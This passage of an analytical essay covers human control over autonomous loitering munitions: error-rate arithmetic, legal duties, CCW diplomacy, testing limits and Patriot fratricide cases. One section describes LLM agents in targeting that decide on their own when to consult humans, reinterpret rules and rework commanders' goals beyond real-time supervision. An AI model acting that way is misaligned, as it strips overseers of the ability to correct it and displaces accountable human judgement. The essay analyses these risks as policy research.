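| Expected false identifications | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Share of identifications that are false | 10% | 69% |
| Chance of at least one false identification | 18% | 87% |

The last row also assumes that the errors are independent of one another. Neither the weapon nor its threshold has changed, and the tests were accurate. The share of false identifications depends on the ratio of civilian to enemy vehicles. If there are E enemy vehicles and C civilian ones, it is

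0.02C / (0.9E + 0.02C)

and it reaches one half when there are 45 civilian vehicles for every enemy vehicle. The officials who approved the munitions could not have known that ratio, because it is a fact about one road on one night. The commander had a reasonable estimate of it, but only for the moment of launch.

I think this is the strongest argument for control after launch. Even a person who was no better than the munitions at identifying targets, and couldn't tell a tractor from a tank on a grainy screen, could see that a long column of traffic had come onto the road and call the munitions back.

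Whether the original launch was acceptable is a separate dispute. The ICRC holds that activating such a weapon is an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles in the area "could reasonably be expected to trigger" strikes, but it gives no numerical threshold. On a strict reading, an 18% chance of at least one false identification might be too high. Under the US directive, developers and commanders need only keep unintended engagements to "acceptable levels". Few people on either side would have approved the launch at 87%.

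### The duty to call off an attack

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that protects civilians in war, applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military, and choose weapons and methods that minimise harm to civilians. If they learn during the attack that the target is not military, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive, they must cancel or pause the attack if feasible. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the ICRC counts this duty among the customary rules that bind every state.

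The ICRC concludes that instructions issued before an attack cannot be a sufficient precaution on their own, because the law imposes a duty that continues during the attack. Commanders must also keep collecting information while the attack is under way, as far as feasible.

In the invented mission, the commander can meet this duty only if someone learns that the road has filled with traffic and someone can recall the munitions. Neither is possible if the munitions have no data link and nobody is watching the road. A defender of such weapons can reply that the commander has broken no rule, because the duty covers only what becomes apparent and what is feasible, and that an artillery officer doesn't break it either when he fails to stop a shell in the air. The reply is hard to fault as a reading of that one clause.

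The ICRC argues that an attacker cannot excuse a missing precaution by citing the limitations of the autonomous weapon if another available weapon would have made the precaution feasible. A commander who could have sent munitions with a data link may therefore have had a duty to send them. This argument is persuasive where such an alternative exists. But if the enemy is jamming every link, a recallable munition may be no easier to stop than one without a data link, and the duty gives no reason to prefer it. Article 57 therefore favours weapons that people can recall but does not ban others.

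Recall could greatly reduce the expected number of wrong strikes. If the 100 civilian vehicles pass through at a steady rate over the hour, the commander should expect two wrong strikes, or about a third of one if she recalls the munitions after ten minutes. This assumes that somebody notices the traffic and acts promptly, which supervisors do not always do.

Engineers could also program the munitions to break off the attack if they counted more than, say, 20 vehicles. The ICRC regards self-deactivation as useful but not enough on its own to fulfil the duty. Such a program responds only to changes the planners foresaw. A vehicle counter would detect the evacuation but miss a ceasefire or an enemy crew trying to surrender.

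How often a commander must make these judgements depends on what counts as one attack. Wood argues that an attack can be a larger concerted effort, so one decision can cover many strikes. Roff and Moyes warned in 2016 that defining an attack this broadly would weaken the law, because the commander would know less about each place where force was used. They admitted that nobody had settled the boundaries of the term. The ICRC treats each engagement as a separate attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. It allows a commander to consider the military advantage of several strikes together if they serve one purpose, such as destroying the radars of a single air-defence system. Strikes on unrelated vehicles across several square kilometres would each need a separate justification.

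The ICRC holds that an attack begins when the weapon is activated, so it must place the main legal assessment before launch, as the United States does. But its standard for that assessment is much more demanding. The commander must be satisfied that every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in the area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful, allowing for changes she could reasonably foresee.

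### When tight limits are enough

Defenders of judgement before launch can accept that standard and answer that commanders already know how to meet it. Commanders can restrict the weapon to a small area, a short time and a narrow type of target, so that conditions at the strike are much like those at launch.

This reply works when the commander would have accepted the worst case that the limits allow. Suppose troops close the only road, so that no more than ten civilian vehicles can enter the area. The expected number of wrong strikes then cannot exceed 0.2, as long as the error rate holds. On open sea that civilian ships have left, the expected number is close to zero even with a mediocre recogniser. According to the ICRC, armed forces today mostly use autonomous weapons in conditions like these, against missiles, radars and warships, where civilians are absent or behind barriers, and almost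 always with a supervisor.

The limits do different jobs, and none of them is sufficient everywhere:

- *Time.* If 100 civilian vehicles pass in an hour, about eight pass in five minutes, and the expected number of wrong strikes falls from 2.0 to about 0.17. But a munition that may search for only five minutes will often find nothing, and it has lost most of its advantage over a missile.
- *Area.* A smaller area holds less traffic and is easier to watch. It does not help if the traffic converges on it.
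- *Target type.* Limiting the weapon to objects that are military by nature deals with the truck that carried soldiers this morning and families this afternoon. It also tends to reduce recognition errors, because a submarine looks less like a merchant ship than an army's requisitioned truck looks like anyone else's. It does not remove those errors, and the 0.02 in the invented mission already applies to a weapon that hunts armoured vehicles.
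- *Number of strikes.* A cap of two strikes would bound the damage on the changed road. Nearly two-thirds of the strikes would still hit civilian vehicles, if the munitions came across the vehicles in random order.

So the reply fails when civilians can freely enter the search area and the weapon searches long enough to encounter them. Civilians can freely enter most inhabited places, and loitering munitions are most useful for long searches over contested ground.

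Another worry is whether limits on autonomous weapons last. The ICRC compares these weapons to mines, which also strike without a further human decision. States agreed in 1907 that certain naval mines must become harmless once their users lose control of them. A 1996 protocol on landmines required fencing, monitoring and limits on how long the mines stayed active. Most states soon judged this inadequate for mines that target people and banned them in 1997. The treaty on cluster munitions, by contrast, exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each is designed to engage a single object and can destroy and deactivate itself. Those limits are built into the weapon, whereas a fence depends on troops to maintain it. This suggests that design limits are more dependable than limits set by orders, although the comparison with mines is imperfect because a mine can lie in the ground for decades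 and a loitering munition runs out of fuel in hours.

### How much human agency must remain

The argument about limits assumes that a person sets them, but armed forces have begun to plan for AI agents that would do some of this work. Such an agent is a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, connected to tools and a memory. It plans a series of steps, carries them out, checks the results and repeats this until it reaches its goal. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, notes that the Pentagon promised agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" in its AI strategy of January 2026. The Pentagon has also offered a $100 million prize for software that would let commanders direct autonomous vehicles in plain language. Davidovic finds it unclear how far armed forces have got with such agents.

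Her main concern is data fusion, which means combining drone video, radar, intercepted messages and patrol reports into one picture. A commander might tell an agent that one of several trucks is carrying a hostage and ask which one. The agent could search every feed and find three cameras that picked up a patch of blue matching the hostage's clothes. With older software, programmers would have had to anticipate that goal.

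Davidovic argues that the features that make these agents useful also displace human judgement:

1. *Initiative.* The agent can decide when to consult a person. If its records show that tree shade altered the colour of a similar vehicle last time, it may go ahead on a lower confidence score without asking.
2. *Interpretation.* Even if programmers write a rule about when to consult a person, the language model has to interpret the rule.
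3. *Goals.* The agent breaks an order such as holding the air over one sector into smaller goals and reorders them as conditions change, so it reworks what the commander meant.
4. *Memory.* Two situations that look identical to the commander may lead to different results because of what the agent has stored. Investigators may then struggle to tell whether it knew more than the commander or made a mistake.

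She then proposes a minimum requirement for human agency that everyone in the debate should accept, whether they talk about judgement or control. Under it, human judgement must be a key part of both the explanation and the justification of what happened. She means "key part" in the ordinary sense, as one of the first things we would mention if someone asked why this target was hit and not another.

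The invented mission meets this minimum at launch. If a munition hits a tractor, the commander's decision to send it to that area for that hour and accept a known error rate explains the strike. After the evacuation, her judgement explains a strike less well, because she assessed the road as it was before. If an agent had drawn the search area and set the threshold from its own records, her judgement would explain very little.

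Davidovic considers the objection that people already exercised judgement when they built and tested the agent. She agrees that people need not decide every step, but thinks that once the agent keeps revising the plan, developers' and commanders' intentions are too far from the outcome to explain it. She also considers the objection that people could supervise the agent. She replies that it would handle so much data that only another AI system could keep up, and people would then be judging that system's reports rather than the targets.

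The last objection is that a person can still approve the final strike. Davidovic compares this person to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer left out his alibi. The prosecutor signed the papers, but the officer's choice of what to pass on explains the wrongful charge. The comparison counts against both the US position and critics who would be satisfied with a human approving each strike. It is limited, though, because commanders have always depended on staff who filter information, and a police officer who hides an alibi can be questioned and punished. The new problem with an agent is that there is no person in the officer's position to question or punish.

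Davidovic's claim that humans cannot supervise these agents in real time is a prediction, because she argues from how the agents work and reports no trials of them. She thinks a ban would be unrealistic and recommends that governments stop treating nominal human involvement as a main safeguard, develop new ways of testing agents, include some rules that no language model interprets, and limit how far human judgement may be from the outcome. She still expects human judgement to improve safety for simpler systems, such as object recognition on one-way munitions.

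### Where states stand

Governments discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. It has 128 parties, any of which can block a new measure, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. An expert group spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of preparatory talks, the chair announced that the group had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. He said the report requires control and human judgement and specifies how people exercise them.

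Despite the consensus, states disagreed considerably. Austria complained at the same talks that a few delegations had forced the deletion of important paragraphs at the last minute. Russia called human control important but wanted each state to choose what form that control takes. Türkiye said, according to another United Nations transcript, that the text creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control of a weapon in every phase of its use. On Türkiye's reading, a government could accept the text and still rely entirely on judgements made before launch.

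The wording seems to have moved in that direction too. The December draft in the CCW GGE's *Rolling Text* (2025) used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". On 1 September, Human Rights Watch urged delegates to put "human" before both nouns. The chair and Türkiye afterwards spoke of "control and human judgment", which suggests that the proposal failed. In August, the ICRC had objected in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that the draft no longer limited the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, and that it did not ban weapons that target people. The ICRC still considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

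At the Review Conference in Geneva, which decided what to do with this text, seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. Russian procedural objections led to the cancellation of some sessions, according to diplomats cited in InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), and the talks ended after four in the morning on Saturday, 21 November. The expert group now has two years to develop an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding, News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, said that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had supported a call for negotiations at the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee in October.

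Some observers and former military officials want states to prepare for talks outside the convention, where no single country could block a treaty. Governments negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines this way. The United States, Russia and Israel never joined it and would probably stay out of a similar ban on autonomous weapons.

Two days before the conference ended, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks mentions this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.) China's state news agency reported only that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, according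 to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

Bessent's statements in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* are compatible with both views of control. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", which might include the choice of each target, but also that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second statement would allow the invented mission because a commander launches it, and a few munitions over one road may not count as a major operation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with people, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

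## Does a learned system behave in the field as it did when approved?

The calculations so far assume that the munitions make mistakes at the rate measured in testing. Defenders of judgement before launch rely on that assumption more than critics do. If the true error rate on the night is not the 0.02 the commander accepted, she took a risk nobody had described to her, and her judgement at launch is worth correspondingly less.

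In the earlier example of a night launch, there were two enemy vehicles and ten civilian ones in the area. If the munitions mistook a civilian vehicle for an enemy one with probability 0.10, instead of the 0.02 found in testing, the commander should still expect 1.8 correct identifications, but 1.0 false one instead of 0.2. About 36% of identifications would be false, up from 10%, and the chance of at least one false identification would rise from 18% to 65%.

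The evacuation pushed the share of false identifications higher than this, to 69%, but anyone watching the road could see the evacuation. When the error rate changes, the road still looks as the commander expected, so she has no reason to recall the munitions until somebody inspects a wreck.

### How the error rate can change

If the developers stop training the recogniser before the munitions enter service, it gives the same score to the same image every time, so any change in its error rate comes from the images. Engineers use the term distribution shift for a difference between the conditions in which they trained and tested a system and those in which it is used.

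It takes very little to produce one. Imagine that the testers divided their pictures of civilian vehicles into clear views and poor ones, with dust, bad light or a hedge in the way. The recogniser wrongly accepts 1% of the vehicles in clear views and 11% of those in poor views. If a tenth of the test pictures were poor views, the overall rate was

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.11 = 0.02

On the night of the mission there is smoke over the road, and nine views in ten are poor:

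0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.11 = 0.10

The recogniser is the same and the testers made no mistake, but the average they reported was for a different mixture of views from the one the commander got. If they had given her both figures, she could have worked out the 0.10 before launching. Reporting a separate error rate for each condition takes little extra work, but it doesn't help with conditions that the tests left out. If no test picture showed snow, for example, she would have no error rate for snow to include in her calculation.

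Unlike smoke, an enemy deliberately tries to make the recogniser fail. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on military technology, describes how engineers working for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA spent six days teaching a system to detect approaching Marines. They then invited eight Marines to reach it undetected, and all eight did. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree. A human sentry would have spotted them very easily. The engineers had trained the system to recognise walking Marines, but not Marines moving under a box.

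Russian crews in Ukraine have done something similar since 2024 by welding metal sheds over their tanks. A recogniser trained on pictures of ordinary tanks will probably miss many of these. That lowers the 0.9 in the invented mission and spoils the attack, but it doesn't by itself endanger anyone else. The obvious fixes are to lower the threshold or to train the recogniser to treat a shed on tracks as a tank, and either could endanger civilians because farm trailers and actual sheds may then also be identified as tanks.

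The Department of Defense defines failure broadly, including decoys, spoofing and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" alongside coding errors and malfunctions. By this standard, a munition that dives on a tractor has failed even if its software did not malfunction. This is better than a standard limited to software malfunctions because it makes developers responsible for anticipating enemy actions and weather.

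Developers can also change the behaviour themselves by retraining the system. When an engineer corrects a rule in a programmed system, she can often work out which other rules the correction affects. Retraining adjusts internal values that every classification shares, so adding pictures of snow-covered tanks can alter how the system scores buses in summer. The armed forces may struggle to identify such changes because they may not know what data the earlier version was trained on. An Air Force respondent to a survey by federal auditors said that contractors' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

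Finally, a commander may use a weapon in ways its testers never tried, for example by sending munitions that passed their tests over farmland into a town, or by running a system for much longer than its designers intended. US commanders are not supposed to do this, but in a war they may not realise they are doing it.

### What testing can prove

Testers can establish a good deal about a weapon whose workings they can't read. The basic calculation applies to any system, learned or programmed. If a weapon fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean record is good evidence against a given p only if that p would rarely have produced one. By the usual convention "rarely" means at most 5% of the time, so the testers need

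(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Solving for n gives the number of consecutive clean trials that rules out a failure rate of p or worse with 95% confidence.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Testers need roughly 3/p trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below p, so a limit ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials. For a 1% limit, they need 299 trials if there are no failures and 473 if there is one.

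Testers can run that many trials with a cheap munition, or with a recogniser that can be tested on stored pictures. They can't do so with a large missile, because nobody fires 2,995 of them in testing. This is partly why it matters what people accept as a trial.

Test pictures can easily fail to be independent of one another. Suppose testers collect 299 pictures at ten sites, and the errors depend mostly on the site, with the recogniser tending to get everything right at some sites and many things wrong at others. This is closer to ten trials than to 299, and ten clean trials rule out only a failure rate of 26% or more. Successive frames from one drone flight are even less independent, since they show the same few vehicles from almost the same angle.

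More seriously, the guarantee covers only the population from which the testers drew their trials. If they sampled vehicles at random from summer roads in one region, they have bounded the failure rate only for summer roads in that region. More trials of the same kind tighten the bound but don't extend it to other places or seasons. A weapon could pass 2,995 trials in July and still fail one time in ten in January.

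Benjamin Recht and colleagues showed in 2019 that even small changes in the data can make image-recognition software less accurate. They rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, following the original method as closely as they could. The programs they tested were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new photographs. Such programs have become much better since then, but this drop occurred even though nobody was trying to change the conditions or fool the software.

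Testers cannot cover every condition a weapon might meet in the field. Four seasons, five kinds of terrain and five kinds of weather make 100 combinations, and ruling out a 1% failure rate in each takes 29,900 trials without a failure. That many trials are feasible in simulation, but simulated images differ from what a real seeker records, so testers must also run real trials to show that the simulation is close enough. Testing all these combinations would still miss new enemy tactics.

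So testing can show where a weapon is reliable, and the people who launch it need to know where that reliability ends. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times (*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, 2026) that human judgement over a military AI system requires "robustly understanding a system's operating boundaries". The two schools could agree on that, but they would still disagree about whether a commander who knows the boundaries at launch will know when the munitions have crossed them.

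### Dhahran

The best-documented case of a weapon operating outside the conditions it was tested in did not involve machine learning. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. Congressional auditors traced the failure to a rounding error.

The battery's computer counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. Because 0.1 has no finite binary form and the computer kept only 24 bits of it, the clock lost about a ten-millionth of a second at every count. The radar used the time to predict a window where an approaching missile would be at the next look, and the software discarded anything outside it. After eight hours of continuous running, the window was off by about 55 metres, which did no harm. The Dhahran battery had been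 running for about 100 hours, so its clock was off by a third of a second and its window by nearly 700 metres, which left the Scud outside the window.

The designers had expected crews to move a Patriot battery often and switch it off between moves, which would have reset the clock. They had also designed it mainly for use against aircraft, which are much slower than Scuds. The Army had learned about the drift from Israeli data two weeks before the strike. On 21 February it warned users about "very long" running times but did not tell them how long was too long. Corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the strike.

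Defenders of autonomous weapons can fairly cite this case as evidence that programmed rules also fail outside the conditions the engineers imagined, so nobody should compare learned systems with a programmed ideal. But the case also shows an advantage of programmed systems. Once the auditors had found the cause, they could calculate the error for any number of hours of running time, and the Army could have told crews exactly when to restart. Engineers can't make that calculation for a learned recogniser that has started to accept tractors as targets. They can measure how often it does so, but they will have trouble predicting which tractors it will accept.

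### Measurements of learned recognition

Few armed forces publish figures on how learned target recognition copes with new conditions, and the clearest ones are several years old. In 2021 an Air Force general, Daniel Simpson, described an experimental recogniser that had learned to find a missile seen at a slant. On views from nearly overhead, it was right perhaps 25% of the time, though its confidence scores implied 90%. The overconfidence is more worrying than the low accuracy, because a strict confidence threshold would not have screened out the errors.

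Bloomberg reported in 2024 on tests of Maven, the Pentagon's main software for finding objects in imagery. Soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, whose accuracy fell below 30% in snow. Developers have surely raised all these figures since. The drop in snow is more informative than the figures themselves, because it shows how much a system's accuracy in the conditions it meets can differ from its overall accuracy.

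The Army is working on this weakness. ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones* describes a recogniser that learns from pictures gathered in a range of environments so that it can find camouflaged targets in poor conditions. This should help, because more battlefield conditions would fall within the tested range. The Army plans a live flight test at Yuma Proving Ground in the Arizona desert, but even an excellent result there would be weak evidence of how well the recogniser would work in a snowy field in eastern Europe.

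Evidence from Ukraine is more favourable to autonomy, but it measures how often drones hit targets that a pilot has usually already chosen. Kateryna Bondar estimated in 2025 that software guiding a drone through the last part of its flight raised the hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. The main reason is that jamming and terrain cut the pilot's link when he needs it most. This is a serious point for critics, because the human alternative also gets much worse in field conditions. However, the hit rate is almost no evidence of how often the software would pick the wrong object if it had to choose for itself, which is the number the invented mission depends on.

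### What the Pentagon must do after fielding

Section 3 of the US directive requires testing and monitoring to continue after approval, regardless of how the armed forces bought the weapon. The main duties after the first round of operational tests are as follows.

- *Data collection.* Programmes must collect data from the system as the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's chief weapons tester, directs.
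- *Retesting changes.* Any further change to the system must undergo appropriate testing to make sure that it has not degraded critical safety features. Testers should use automated tools and simulation where they can.
- *New operating states.* An operating state is a condition of the system, such as searching or diving. Tests must identify new ones, and on the Director's instructions each gets its own testing. If a change alters how the system can move from one state to another, the whole weapon may need a new operational test.
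- *Monitoring.* The service or agency that owns the weapon must watch for changes in its design or its surroundings that call for more testing.

These rules are sensible, and the monitoring duty directly covers distribution shift. The rules on operating states fit older software better, because a retrained recogniser may search and then dive in the same order as before, with the same states, yet accept a different set of vehicles as targets. The general duty to retest any change would still catch this if someone treats the rate of false identifications as a critical safety feature, a phrase the Department of Defense doesn't define. The new version also needs another senior review if it differs enough from the approved one, for example in its algorithms or expected environment.

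Much depends on the Director's office, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut to 46 people in May 2025, roughly half its earlier size.

A further problem with monitoring, which the rules don't mention, is that the evidence consists of wrong strikes. Suppose the error rate has risen from the approved 0.02 to 0.10, and the commander runs the same mission three times with ten civilian vehicles in the area each time. She should expect three wrong strikes in total. At the approved rate, three or more would happen only about 2% of the time, so a careful analyst would then conclude that something had changed. A single wrong strike would not be enough evidence, because even at the approved rate one in five or six missions produces at least one.

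Checking how a learned system behaves in the field requires knowing what each munition hit. A loitering munition destroys its own camera when it strikes, so nobody can tell whether it hit a tank or a tractor unless it transmits its last pictures or another drone inspects the wreck. An enemy can block those pictures by jamming the link. Commanders most want autonomy where jamming is heavy, so monitoring is likely to be worst there.

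### What the auditors found

The best public evidence on whether programmes do this monitoring is *Artificial Intelligence*, a report the Government Accountability Office (GAO) published on 14 October 2026. It examines how the Pentagon carries out "Responsible AI", the department's term for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. In the summer of 2025, GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, including all five armed services and Cyber Command. Each answered for one AI project, and the projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

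EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* reports that seven respondents said someone would monitor their systems after deployment, three did not know, and none said that nobody would. Four said that no requirements for their project matched the Defense Department's Responsible AI principles.

The survey is too small to show that any weapon programme is breaking the directive, and some projects were too new for officials to know who will do the monitoring. But developers have to prepare for monitoring before a system deploys, by building in the logging and data links and budgeting for people to review the results. An official who doesn't know whether a system will be monitored probably hasn't designed for it.

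The principles have an uncertain status. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that they come from a memo, not a formal instruction. Directive 3000.09 gives them more force for weapons by requiring that AI in weapons be consistent with the department's 2022 plan for carrying out the principles. It also takes its definition of "robust AI" from that plan. As of April 2026, 29 of the plan's 64 lines of work were incomplete, Military Times reported. The office responsible had filled three of its ten posts, and officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

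The auditors had already warned in February 2022 that someone must continuously monitor AI after deployment in case new data damage its performance, according to HS Today's *‘Critical Oversight, Resources, and Provisions’ Needed for DoD Acquisitions*. The two recommendations in the 2026 report concern the office's staffing and a charter for the council, and the Pentagon accepted both.

### Whether retraining solves the problem

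Supporters of learned systems have a good reply to much of this. The same property that lets a recogniser go wrong in unforeseen ways also lets developers correct it without understanding why it went wrong, by training it on correctly labelled examples of its mistakes. The engineers who fixed the Patriot, by contrast, had to find the rounding error first.

The reply has practical support. Soldiers in an Army unit have given feedback on the performance of the recogniser that ExecutiveGov describes, so that its developers can adapt it quickly to new missions. Ukraine has far more material. Reuters reported that a single Ukrainian system had collected two million hours of drone footage by late 2024. An army that sees a new kind of camouflage could, in principle, send out a recogniser trained on it within days, and the directive's requirement for quick reprogramming encourages this. Raising the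 identification threshold is an even faster remedy for false identifications, though it lets some tanks escape.

Retraining therefore works well against slow changes that somebody has noticed. It cannot help with the first strikes after a change, and in the example above it took about three wrong strikes to notice the change. At Dhahran, the corrected software already existed but was not delivered in time, and the warning sent to crews was too vague to act on.

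Updating a system quickly also leaves less time to test it. Developers can run a new version overnight on every picture they have stored, which is a good way to check whether it now fails on cases the old version handled. Testing it in the new condition is harder, because they have few pictures of that condition and may have used most of them for retraining. To rule out a 1% failure rate there, they need 299 independent scenes that were not used to train the recogniser. If they release the update without that test, they replace a system that has a known fault with one whose faults nobody has measured. Sometimes that will be the right choice, particularly if the old version is useless. But the person who decides can no longer rely on the tests behind the original approval, and the new version may need its own senior review, which makes the emergency waiver more attractive.

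### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The same disagreement about reliability led to a court case in 2026. In July 2025, Anthropic had signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The Congressional Research Service reports that the department later asked AI companies to allow their models to be used for "all lawful purposes", after Anthropic had asked how the military was using its model, Claude. Anthropic was willing to adapt its rules but refused to allow Claude to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

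Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons only because the models were not yet reliable enough. If later models pass demanding tests under realistic conditions, his argument gives no further reason to refuse such weapons, though someone who thinks people must be able to reconsider every attack would still object. He was speaking in February 2026 about the models of that time, so tests of much older models are not a fair check on his claim.

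The objection also applies to fewer systems than its wording may suggest. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that criticism of one type of military AI does not always transfer to another. A tank recogniser takes a picture and outputs a score, so testers can at least define a trial and list the conditions they have covered. A general-purpose language model accepts almost any input and can respond in almost any way, so testers would find it much harder to define a trial under the same conditions, and the guarantee from 299 clean trials means less. This strengthens Amodei's doubts about frontier models, but those doubts are not an argument against the munitions in the invented mission. As of April 2026, no such model was publicly known to be running inside an autonomous weapon.

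The Pentagon has not publicly answered with test results. It maintains that the armed forces, not a supplier, should decide among lawful uses. Hegseth had also argued in January that the risks "of moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". He thus accepted that the systems may misbehave but considered delay worse. He may be right about a particular weapon in a particular war, but nobody can tell without testing to estimate how often the weapon would misbehave.

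When negotiations failed, President Trump ordered federal agencies on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon had relied on two separate legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts. A federal judge in San Francisco ruled one designation unlawful in August. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other on 25 September by two votes to one.

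ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for treating Anthropic as a risk, because the company builds restrictions into Claude and might alter the model to stop it doing things the Pentagon considered authorised. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but thought them irrelevant to the legal definition. They did not decide whether Claude was reliable enough for weapons. The Pentagon's worry was a version of the one in this dispute, that a system might behave differently in use from what its buyers had been led to expect.

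In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the Pentagon had announced its decision first and found the reasons afterwards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, since it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

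## Can a supervisor stop the weapon in time?

On the evacuated road, the commander could have called the munitions back because a long column of traffic is easy to see. That argument holds only if someone watching a screen notices the traffic, understands what it means and acts before the munitions dive. Those who defend relying on human judgement before launch doubt that people can do this reliably. If they are right, supervision after launch may give only the appearance of control.

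A supervisor can cancel a single strike or call off the whole mission. To cancel a strike, she must act after the weapon selects a target and before it hits, which often leaves only seconds. She may have minutes to call off a mission, for instance because a ceasefire has begun, so supervision can still be useful even if she is far too slow to cancel strikes.

### What a veto needs

To cancel a strike, a supervisor needs four things at the same moment:

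- *A working link.* The weapon has to send her its data and receive an order back.
- *A view of the target.* She has to see what the weapon has selected, with enough of the surroundings to notice a mistake. A symbol labelled "tank" gives her nothing to check.
- *Time.* Noticing, judging and sending the order must together take less time than the weapon takes to strike.
- *Willingness to overrule the machine.* She has to trust her own judgement over the software's, often while unsure of both.

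If each of these conditions held in nine strikes out of ten, independently of the others, all four would hold in about two strikes out of three. Improving one condition does not help in a strike where another fails.

### The arithmetic of seconds

Suppose a munition hits a vehicle 12 seconds after selecting it. The supervisor takes 5 seconds to notice the alert, 8 to study the picture and decide, and 3 to send the order to stop. Her order arrives after 16 seconds, 4 seconds too late, so she cannot prevent the strike even though she has the controls and the authority to stop it.

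Engineers could program the munition to circle for ten seconds before it dives. The supervisor would then have 22 seconds to stop it, 6 more than she needs. The delay matters little when the target is a truck, although the truck may reach cover. Defenders can't wait that long to stop an incoming missile, because a missile flying at a kilometre per second covers ten kilometres in that time.

Too many targets can overwhelm a supervisor even when she has plenty of time for each one. Suppose she has a full minute to intervene on each target, but the weapons select six targets a minute and each takes 15 seconds to review. She can check only four a minute, so two go unchecked. Giving her two minutes per target would only postpone the problem, because the backlog would still grow by two every minute. If she cannot tell in advance which targets deserve attention, a third of the false identifications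 go unchecked. If she catches 80% of the false identifications she checks, she stops only about 53% of the total.

The number of operators needed is at least the number of targets per minute multiplied by the minutes needed to review each one. Here that is 6 × 0.25 = 1.5, so two people could keep up if targets arrived evenly. But targets tend to arrive in bursts during an attack, and two people could not keep up with a burst. Software could pass on only the doubtful cases, but its confidence scores would have to be reliable, and the Air Force's experimental missile recogniser gave scores that were far too high.

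The weapon's default determines what happens when an overloaded operator leaves two targets unchecked. If the weapon needs her approval to strike, both targets escape. If it strikes unless she objects, it hits both and may kill civilians, even though her workload is the same.

### Two aircraft over Iraq and Kuwait

The best evidence on supervision in combat comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. *Patriot Wars*, by the Army psychologist Hawley (2017), explains that Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it will not fire until an operator authorises the engagement, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it.

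On 22 March 2003 a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait. According to the account of the inquiry in the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and the Patriot crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They interrogated the aircraft's identification transponder, which should have replied automatically with a friendly code, but got no answer, probably because the transponder's power supply had failed. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired.

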